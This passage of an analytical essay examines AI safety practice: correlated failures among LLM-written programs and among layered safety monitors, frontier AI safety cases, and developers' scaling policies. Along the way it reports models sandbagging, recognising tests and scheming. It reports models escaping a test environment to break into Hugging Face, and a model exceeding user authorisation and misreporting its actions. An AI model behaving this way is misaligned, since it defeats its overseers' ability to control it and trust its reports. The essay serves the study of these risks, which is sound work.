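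N-version programming therefore had a mixed record before anyone tried it with AI. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues say in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) that its cost and reduced benefits have confined it to a few specialised, high-assurance uses. AI has removed much of the cost, since a developer can now generate fifty versions of a program in an afternoon.

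### Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents

In June 2026 Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They kept the original specification, the million random inputs and the entry test, in which a program had to get 200 cases right. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, each of which produced one program. Forty-eight of the programs passed the entry test.

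Many of the programs were excellent, and 27 never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Even when two failing programs came from different agent systems, they often failed on exactly the same inputs (87 of 158 pairs).

Most of the failures came from two of the program's fifteen conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a straight line, that circle is huge, even though a much smaller one would contain them. Within each of the three programming languages, programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs, so this mistake probably accounts for nearly all the shared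 failures.

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all, and let each trio vote. Single programs failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, and trios on 131. For comparison, independence would have predicted at most

3 × (387 / 1,000,000)² ≈ 0.00000045

or about 0.45 failures per million inputs. It is "at most" because the programs had different failure rates, which makes the average product for two different programs smaller than the square of the overall average. Voting removed two-thirds of the failures, yet the trios still failed roughly 290 times as often as independent programs would have.

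Much of the fall from 387 to 131 also came from one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting is very good at removing a mistake that only one program makes, so the other two programs in a trio could outvote this one. But if two programs in a trio make the same mistake about circles, the wrong answer wins the vote. No trio failed on more than 419 inputs, so voting protected against the worst case much better than against shared mistakes.

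Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy, and for ordinary software that seems right. A team that can cheaply remove two-thirds of its failures this way should consider it, but multiplying failure rates together to claim that the system fails less than once in a million runs would be badly wrong. The experiment used only one small task, and each set-up wrote just one program, so the exact numbers could easily change in a repeat.

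### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira and colleagues published a broader study the following month. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They then measured how much of the possible benefit voting delivered:

effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability alone) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability alone)

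Reliability here means the share of problems on which all tests pass. Single programs averaged 0.88, and a vote among five raised this to 0.91. The effectiveness was 0.44, which implies that five independent programs would have reached about 0.95. Effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs, so adding two more hardly helped.

The choice of models mattered most. When all three programs came from the same model, effectiveness was 0.27, compared with 0.44 for groups that mixed models. Using different programming languages helped a little. Using different prompts hardly helped, even when a prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The best pairing of models reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

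No combination of models beat the best single one. The most reliable pair scored 0.97, while its stronger model scored 0.98 alone. A company with one excellent model may therefore do better using it alone than combining it with worse ones.

Failures coincided even more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This is a problem for using redundancy as a safety measure, because a second program would be most useful on unusual inputs. The researchers also read about 650 flawed programs and found that failures which looked different often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most shared the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged.

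The models in this study were mostly small or fairly old, and the stronger ones had more distinctive failures, so newer models might fail more independently of one another. But many of the more recent models that Ron and colleagues used, which came from several companies, still made the same mistake about circles.

### When one model checks another

In both studies, AI models wrote programs that voted, and no model checked another model's work. AI developers often want redundancy in which one model does check another. They may build defence in depth largely out of learned systems, by training one model to refuse dangerous requests, having a second screen what users type, and having a third monitor what the first one does.

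If each of three layers misses one attack in a hundred and they fail independently, one attack in a million gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in a hundred gets through, just as with a single layer. The real rate is presumably somewhere in between, and we can't work it out from the number of layers.

The programming studies give some reason to expect a model and its monitor to share failures. The mistakes in those programs came from the models, and Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data as one possible reason why different models made the same ones. A model that wrongly treats the circle through three points as the smallest circle around them would probably approve a program that makes the same mistake. But reviewing a program differs from writing one, because a reviewer can run the program and only has to detect that something is wrong. The effectiveness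 of 0.44 for voting programs therefore doesn't estimate how well one model can monitor another.

Attackers make the problem harder because they search for inputs that get past every layer, whereas Knight and Leveson, and later Ron and colleagues, drew their inputs at random. Shared weaknesses that random testing rarely triggers could therefore matter a great deal.

Developers can use Knight and Leveson's method to measure whether safety layers fail independently. They can run the same attacks against every layer, count how often the layers fail together, and compare that with the rate expected if the failures were independent. Suppose 2% of attacks get past a model's own refusals, and a monitor misses 5% of attacks overall. If the failures were independent, 0.1% of attacks would get past both. If the measured figure is 1%, the monitor is stopping only half of the attacks that reach it, even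 though it catches 95% of attacks overall. A monitor that missed 10% of attacks, but independently of the model, would let only 0.2% past both layers.

A developer should therefore choose a second layer partly for how differently it fails from the first. Another copy of the same model with a stricter prompt is probably a poor choice, since changing the prompt helped so little with the programs. A monitor from a different company may be better. The neuron-based detectors that Shone and Dunlap tried could be worth adding despite their lower accuracy, if they catch attacks that trained classifiers miss. Limits outside the model, such as the restricted permissions that David C recommends against prompt injection, have a clearer advantage because clever wording doesn't affect them.

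## Are frontier AI safety cases the same thing as safety cases in older industries?

After a developer measures how often safety layers fail together, somebody still has to combine that number with the other evidence about the system and decide whether the system is safe enough to use. In Britain's nuclear, defence and offshore oil industries, the reasoning for that decision goes into a safety case. AI researchers have proposed that developers of frontier models write safety cases too.

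### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose the operator of an oil platform claims that a gas leak at a certain pump won't kill anyone. The evidence might include test records for the gas detectors and shut-off valves. Those records alone don't show that a leak won't kill anyone, so the operator also needs to argue that the detectors will detect a leak within seconds, the valves will cut off the gas, and too little gas will have escaped to explode. An inspector could accept every test record and still reject the argument, perhaps because the detectors are usually upwind of the pump.

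*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) traces safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. Researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard developed a theory of them in the 1990s. They wanted engineers to set out an explicit argument that a system is safe, develop it alongside the system, and maintain it while the system was in use. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) describes how a nuclear safety case sorts a plant's components by their importance to safety and analyses the design against the regulator's requirements. The regulator must approve the safety case before the plant gets a licence.

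Offshore oil companies began writing safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when fuel leaked from a pump on the North Sea platform and the explosions and fire killed 167 of the 229 people on board. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp explain in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* that the industry had until then followed detailed rules, which gave companies little reason to study the dangers of their own platforms. Regulations introduced in 1992 required each operator to show that it had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this standard, an operator can stop adding safety measures only when further ones would cost far more than they were worth.

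An offshore safety case lasts as long as the installation, and the operator has to review it regularly. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), can refuse to accept it. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE had assessed 225 cases for existing installations by November 1995 and refused none. However, HSE accepted many of them only after the operators, who needed its acceptance, had committed to major improvements.

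### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a very hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had recently been judged safe in a safety case.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, described that case to an audience of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Ministry of Defence had outsourced it to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who spent four years on it. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods at their home base had helped, and few people there knew that the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The manufacturers had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. That risk came from fuel and hot pipes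 running close together in a compartment with no fire-suppression system.

The Nimrod Review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, found that people had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the safety case became paperwork. This was cargo-cult adoption within one of the industries that AI borrows from. The ministry had the documents and signatures, but nobody was seriously looking for ways the aircraft could kill its crew.

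Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote very long documents about it, partly to justify their invoices. Auditors paid more attention to whether people had followed the process than to whether the argument was sound. A public inquiry into a rail crash had heard similar complaints years earlier.

Yet Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them. He wanted them to be shorter, written in-house with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Although the Nimrod's own safety case was worthless, the Review concluded that a careful one would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash.

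*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) summarises Nancy Leveson's criticism that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that the people assessing them may not notice. An assessor who spends weeks following someone else's argument can easily check its steps but forget to ask what is missing. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin asked why, if this bias is such a problem, it doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf. His challenge is reasonable, but those engineers also have detailed technical standards to check a design against, which would help them notice an omission.

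### Have safety cases made anything safer?

The best evidence on outcomes comes from offshore oil, and it isn't very strong. HSE's *An interim evaluation* found evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2–1.4 billion by the end of 1995. According to Oil & Gas Journal, the evaluation estimated that the average worker's risk had fallen by about 70%. But that estimate used a sample of figures from the operating companies, which had just spent heavily on the new system and needed the regulator to accept their safety cases.

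Acheampong and colleagues analysed oil and gas leaks between 1995 and 2011, allowing for factors such as each installation's age, type, location and water depth. Leaks became significantly less common, by an average of 3.2% a year according to Energy Voice. Over 16 years, that would compound to a fall of about 40%. However, the data begin three years after the regulations, so they can't show whether leaks were declining before then. There was also no comparison group, because every installation needed a safety case. Progress was also uneven. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* notes a rise in major and significant leaks while HSE was aiming to cut them by 10% a year.

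Habli and colleagues work on safety cases themselves, but they describe the evidence for the method's value as poor. Most of it consists of interviews, literature reviews, and accounts of successful projects. They add that the evidence for most other safety methods is also poor. Engineers who use safety cases mostly think they work, but practitioners' opinion is one of the weaker kinds of evidence for borrowing a practice from another industry.

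### Two proposals for frontier models

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, admit there is little empirical evidence for safety cases. They still recommend using them, mainly because writing out an argument exposes its gaps, and because a safety case doesn't commit anyone to particular tests that may soon be out of date. In their scheme, the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and the company's leadership or a regulator decides. All of them assume the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise.

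Their cases have four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. The scope matters a lot for AI. In their example, the developer allows for a year of expected improvement in how well people can prompt the model and build software around it. Once the model's abilities exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

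Clymer and colleagues focus on the arguments. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond, and distinguish four reasons to think the diamond is safe.

| Argument | Why the robber won't steal the diamond | Why the AI won't cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It isn't capable enough, even with no restrictions |
| Control | The robber is in jail | Restrictions and monitoring would stop it |
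| Trustworthiness | The robber doesn't steal | It could, but it reliably behaves well |
| Deference | The head of the security firm says the diamond is secure | A trustworthy AI adviser says it is safe |

They expect developers to move down this list as models improve. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities, so its developer could no longer argue that it was harmless.

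To build the whole case, the developer first describes the system and its setting. It then lists the outcomes it must prevent and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. Next, it divides the system into parts and considers how each part could cause a catastrophe alone and how several could do so together. Clymer and colleagues modelled this analysis on an established engineering method for studying how components fail. The case covers a limited period called the deployment window, and the developer needs a new assessment to extend it.

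### Arguing that a model can't help hackers

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed example of an inability argument. A developer would use the template to argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template first separates familiar kinds of attack from entirely new ones. For familiar attacks, the argument is roughly as follows.

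1. The developer lists the ways that someone could use the model to do harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical person with no security training looks for weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model can't make this person as effective as an apprentice in cybersecurity.
2. Nobody can test that claim on a real power grid, so the developer chooses substitute tasks. These are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.
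3. The developer shows that the exercises are a good substitute and that the pass mark is in the right place. Ideally, it has real novices and apprentices try the same exercises.
4. The model attempts the exercises, either by itself or with a person, and scores below the pass mark.
5. The developer shows that the low score reflects the model's real ability. Testers might have used poor prompts or too little extra training, or the model might have deliberately done badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

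The developer starts by testing the attacks that need the least skill, on the theory that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones, so it doesn't have to test every possible attack.

Laying out the argument this way shows how little a low score proves by itself. The score appears only in the fourth step, and it is useless if the exercises are a poor guide to real hacking or the testers didn't try hard enough. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. One is that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model is bad at. Another is that a hostile government might have better training data than the developer and get better hacking performance from the model than the testers did.

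The template states some important claims as assumptions without resolving them, such as that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons a score could be misleadingly low. The paper suggests that the central difficulty for frontier AI safety cases may be knowing whether an analysis is complete, which is close to Leveson's worry.

The developer can't list new attack methods in advance. The template therefore offers evidence that the developer will watch for them, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline in an emergency.

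### The objections of Feakins, Habli and Morgan

In March 2026, three researchers at the University of York criticised this whole line of work from the point of view of the older field. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, begin with the reason AI researchers give for using safety cases at all. Both Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues introduce them by pointing to their use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning like this:

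- *Fact:* Industries where failures can kill people have used safety cases.
- *Premise:* Those industries have useful techniques that will carry over to frontier AI.
- *Conclusion:* Developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.
- *Condition:* If none of the relevant techniques actually carries over, the premise no longer supports the conclusion.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases have departed so far from the methods of older industries that the precedent no longer justifies them. They think developers who only want to present evidence of safety when they release a model should call it something else.

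This is a good reconstruction, but the condition is too easy to satisfy. It fails only if nothing relevant carries over, and the cyber template clearly borrows the notation, the habit of breaking claims into smaller ones, and the practice of recording possible failures. A more useful condition would require the parts that made safety cases effective to carry over. But nobody has firmly established which parts those are, or how effective safety cases were. Habli himself co-wrote the 2020 paper that called the evidence poor. The precedent was therefore weaker than AI researchers made it sound, even before they changed the practice.

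#### A case written at the end

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize frontier AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. Testing, such as checking what happens when a bird hits the engine, is only one part of the safety argument. The AI papers instead tend to argue that a model is safe to release because testers couldn't find anything badly wrong with it.

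The complaint is fair about everything that happens before release, including the choice of training data and whether to train the model at all. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, and Goemans and colleagues built their template for those decisions too. Buhl and colleagues do mention that other industries sometimes begin a safety case before they build the system. After release, Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep monitoring the model and to withdraw its certification if the safety case stops holding.

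Some criticisms of safety cases assume that engineers write them only at the end of development. In 2020, Habli and colleagues could dismiss these criticisms because that assumption was wrong, but it is much closer to the truth for frontier AI. A company that has already spent a fortune training a model will find it very hard to conclude that it should not have done so.

#### Evidence with no argument

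Feakins and colleagues also object to how the cyber template handles new kinds of attack. The template cites three pieces of evidence for the claim that these attacks pose no unacceptable risk, but gives no argument linking the evidence to the claim.

The missing argument matters because monitoring and an emergency procedure show only that a developer intends to respond to a new kind of attack. To support the claim, the developer also has to argue that it would notice the attack and withdraw the model before the harm became unacceptable. Goemans and colleagues themselves say that harm could come faster than monitoring can catch it, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down, but they leave these problems to whoever writes a full safety case. If the template had included a place for the argument, its users would have had to supply one.

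#### Risk cases

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators review a developer's safety case alongside a *risk case*, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. They describe this as putting AI systems on trial. The International AI Safety Report, a large expert review, later cited the idea.

Feakins and colleagues reply that the safety field has already considered risk cases, that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence rejected them, and that they were meant to replace safety cases. They are right about the history, since Haddon-Cave wanted a single document with a new name and a new attitude. But Clymer and colleagues propose adding a second document, written by a different author with a reason to find fault, so the ministry's rejection of Haddon-Cave's version is little evidence about whether theirs would work. The second document also directly addresses Leveson's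 criticism, because people whose job is to attack the argument are more likely to notice what it leaves out. The proposal should be judged on whether it works for AI, and sharing the name "risk case" with Haddon-Cave's version gives it no track record.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion to turn parts of safety cases into fixed standards. They say fixed standards defeat the purpose of a flexible method. But aviation has many such standards, and Clymer and colleagues want to keep each one connected to the safety argument that justifies it.

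### What they would do instead

Feakins and colleagues want developers to base the safety case on risk management that starts before training. Developers would identify the hazards, remove those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. They would log this work, and a named person or body would decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

One example is a model that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The model has this ability because its training data include relevant information, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of that information. So the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can also make a model flatter its users, and whoever is responsible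 for the risk has to decide whether to accept this side effect.

A diagram then lays out the whole argument. The top claim is that the system will not lead to a catastrophe. Two dangers sit below it: help with weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's goals. The argument about each danger covers development, release and the period after release, with evidence for each stage.

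This would improve record-keeping. If a later model proved dangerous, investigators could see what its developers had worried about and what they had decided. Writing the case early might also lead developers to change a decision while that was still easy.

However, this alternative is weaker for AI than for aircraft engines. Engineers can calculate how a design change will affect an engine, but a developer who removes dangerous material from the training data has to test the model to find out what it can still do. Much of the evidence from development will therefore depend on the same kind of testing that Feakins and colleagues consider insufficient. For example, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced a form of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but models can recognise tests, so the rate in real use may be higher.

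Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not work well for AI. Goemans and colleagues made a similar point in 2024, writing that the wider literature on safety cases offers a basic method but doesn't necessarily transfer well to frontier models. The two sides seem to disagree more about where to start. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers should begin with the full method and adapt it, while the AI researchers began with the model tests companies were already doing and tried to make the reasoning behind them explicit.

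Extreme risks cause another difficulty. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending human civilisation, multiplying probability by severity could make the risk infinite. They say ALARP eases this problem because it lets a developer go ahead when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But hardly any precaution is disproportionate to an infinite risk, so ALARP can't resolve the problem unless someone first sets a finite limit on the outcome's severity.

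### Greenblatt's case for risk reports

Some AI safety researchers don't want safety cases to be the main focus. Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, argues that asking researchers to explain why a model is safe will distort their thinking, that the company would want the document to make it look good, and that it would very likely proceed even if nobody could write a convincing one. Greenblatt also expects companies won't produce serious safety cases for the most worrying risks, so the useful information will be in the underlying evidence.

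A *risk report* would collect that evidence without requiring the company to conclude that anything is safe. It would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees, and dangers the company can't rule out. Outside experts with no financial conflict of interest would review the full report, including anything the company removed before publication.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case is supposed to involve gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is repeating a familiar debate from their own field. They are partly right, since Greenblatt's concern about motivated reasoning is very close to what Haddon-Cave found at the Ministry of Defence, where everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A reader on Redwood Research's blog doubted that the name would matter much, because someone inclined to play down a danger could do so in a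 risk report too.

The strongest argument against Greenblatt's proposal, which the essay discusses, is that using risk reports instead of safety cases can weaken the burden of proof on developers. A company that can't show its model is safe has failed to make a safety case, but in a risk report the same lack of clear evidence can look like permission to go ahead. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but predicts that in practice they would write bad safety cases and nobody would stop them.

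That prediction depends on who receives the document. Offshore operators agreed to expensive improvements because they couldn't operate without HSE's acceptance. A frontier developer that writes a safety case for its own board has no such regulator to satisfy, so the burden of proof has little force. In that case, Greenblatt is probably right that a risk report is more useful, because readers can learn from the evidence even if they have no power to act on it. If a regulator could block a release, as Amodei has proposed, a safety case would be much more valuable. Greenblatt also suggests that a risk report might include a safety case along with criticism of it.

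### What developers have published

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies, but most of the detailed work has come from elsewhere. Feakins and colleagues list 13 examples of relevant work. Three are by AI companies: the two policies and Anthropic's sketches of what parts of a future safety case might look like. None of the three is a safety case for a particular released model.

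Anthropic has since published something closer to Greenblatt's proposal. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's first Risk Report is 104 pages long and covers catastrophic risks one at a time. The report contributes to decisions about releasing models but doesn't automatically determine them. The commentary criticizes the report for omitting some risks and suggests a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which Anthropic would explain each omission. This section would take little effort to add and would address part of Leveson's criticism, because readers can challenge a stated omission much more easily than an unstated one.

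Outside review is more limited in AI than in the older industries. METR's October 2026 assessment at Anthropic covered only how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. An HSE inspector, by contrast, assesses the whole safety case for an installation and can refuse to accept it.

Developers don't provide safety cases to the businesses that build products on frontier models either, according to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. The paper says these businesses would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could use as one component of their own. For now, they have to rely on their own tests and whatever developers have chosen to publish.

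## Can AI developers use safety levels and numerical risk limits as older industries do?

Anyone who has to accept or reject a safety case needs some idea of what counts as safe enough. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs use safety levels, each with its own precautions. Aviation and nuclear regulators use numerical limits, such as a maximum rate of catastrophic failures. AI developers have borrowed this system of levels and are starting to try numerical limits.

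### Biosafety levels

American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and the lab needs only an open bench and a sink. Level 2 covers germs such as salmonella. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, so the ventilation draws air into the room and staff enter through two sets of self-closing doors. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into a sealed cabinet.

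These precautions work because each blocks a known route of infection. Biologists learn the routes from patients, animal experiments and past accidents. The laboratory first chooses precautions to suit the germ, and its safety committee then considers the planned work, since growing large amounts of a virus is riskier than testing a blood sample for it.

Engineers can check a laboratory's containment by measuring airflow and testing filters. Federal inspectors also visit laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, and can stop the work. In July 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ordered the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick to halt its research on such germs, partly because of problems with the system that decontaminated its wastewater.

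Biosafety levels fail when people are wrong about what they are handling. In June 2014, staff at one of the CDC's high-containment laboratories sent colleagues anthrax samples that they wrongly believed they had killed. Dozens of staff may have been exposed because they handled the live samples with precautions meant for dead ones, though none fell ill. Nobody keeps a complete count of laboratory infections, so confidence in biosafety levels rests more on understanding how they work than on measured results.

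### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels when it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. ASL-1 covered systems such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the language models of that time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later.

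It is hard to work out which level a model belongs to, because its ability to help someone build a weapon depends on how skilfully people prompt it and what tools they connect to it, and testers may miss that ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed the ASL-3 protections, but it applied them because it could no longer rule out that need. This was sensible, and biologists also take extra care with an unfamiliar germ, but they usually go on to find out how the germ spreads and can then settle on a level.

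OpenAI, whose policy has "High" and "Critical" thresholds, had a similar experience with its model Astra. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking ability, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold. Given suitable tools, it could find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with little human direction. So developers can sometimes settle the question, at least when the answer is yes, because a successful attack proves that the model has the ability. A failed attack may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

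The table compares biosafety levels with the arrangements in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| | Biosafety levels | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the level | Known properties of the germ, and the planned work | Judgements about what the model can do, based on tests and other evidence |
| Who decides | The laboratory's safety committee, using national guidance, with federal oversight of the most dangerous germs | The chief executive and a designated member of staff, with board approval in some cases |
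| How people check containment | Instruments and inspections | Red teaming, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, monitoring, and a roughly yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures |
| What happens after a breach | For the most dangerous germs, a regulator can stop the work | Anthropic investigates, corrects the problem and tells its board if the safety risk is material; it may tell the public |

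Anthropic must have outside experts review the substance of its risk assessment only if a model can automate AI research to a specified degree and the company has removed important information from the published version. The trust that elects much of Anthropic's board can ask for a review at other times.

OpenAI had a breach of containment in the summer of 2026, when two of its models got out of a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The company paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI says it held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter security requirements, and restarted the largest on 28 August. The pause resembles what happened at Fort Detrick, except that OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was ready to start again.

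### How Anthropic's commitments changed

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, in some cases because it found that the original rules didn't work. The first version required tests at least every three months and a safety margin, so that a model would not cross a threshold before the next round of testing. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that one round had been three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform as well as it can, and that tests in one area weren't designed to establish the required margin. It extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, since nobody could yet predict a model's abilities well enough to calculate one.

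Other changes weakened Anthropic's commitments. The company had said it would define each safety level before building models that reached the one below. It dropped this commitment in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied the ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be right, but the timing made it look as though Anthropic had lowered the standard to one it could meet.

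The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic ended its promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained that promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [the industry-wide measures] unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained its own risks.

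Anthropic's reason is that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about these constraints is better than making commitments the company wouldn't keep. Both points are reasonable, but they make the policy very different from biosafety rules, which don't let a laboratory handle Ebola on an open bench just because a rival does. A regulator that bound every company would remove the problem, and Anthropic says that outside governance of all the leading developers would be best.

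Safety levels have mostly fallen out of use. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" to name protections already in place, but it found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. It now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk, an approach much closer to a safety case than to a biosafety level.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The reported problems were that it went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report accurately what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026,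 *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

This is good evidence that an internal test can stop a release. Greenblatt had predicted that a company would very likely go ahead even if nobody could make a convincing case that its model was safe, but OpenAI held back a finished model just before its annual developer conference.

It is weaker evidence for safety levels. GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking had led OpenAI to add safeguards, and the company then released the model. GPT-6.1 was stopped by its poor behaviour in alignment tests, judged at least partly against the previous model. Such a comparison is useful because it doesn't require knowing the true rate of deception in normal use. But it can mislead if one version is better at recognising tests, and it can't show that the previous model was safe enough.

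The decision also cost OpenAI less than abandoning a whole generation of models would have. The company already had GPT-6 Astra, and seven weeks later it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) for the successor. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for deciding whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product. OpenAI sets and applies the bar itself, so it could lower the bar next time, when missing it might cost the company more.

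### Where aviation and nuclear numbers come from

Aviation regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once per billion flight hours. They arrived at that figure from accident records. Serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures of this kind, and divided the allowance among them:

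(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a goal of no more than one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. A large early release of radioactivity should be about ten times rarer.

Engineers can't wait 10,000 years to see whether a reactor meets the goal, so they calculate the figure with *probabilistic risk assessment*. One of its main tools is the fault tree. Engineers put the disaster at the top, work out which combinations of smaller failures could cause it, and continue down to parts such as pumps and valves, whose failure rates are known from years of service. The probabilities of two failures roughly add if either is enough to cause the disaster, and multiply if both have to happen and they are independent.

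Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor has two emergency pumps and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake, then the chance that both fail is

(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about once in 900 attempts. A small common-mode failure has made the system eleven times worse, so the answer is only as good as the engineers' knowledge of what the pumps share.

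The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had five serious meltdowns: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, more than twice the rate set as the American goal. The comparison is rough, because most of these reactors never had to meet that goal and many were old designs. But the three Fukushima meltdowns followed the same tsunami, and fault trees can underestimate the risk from shared causes like this.

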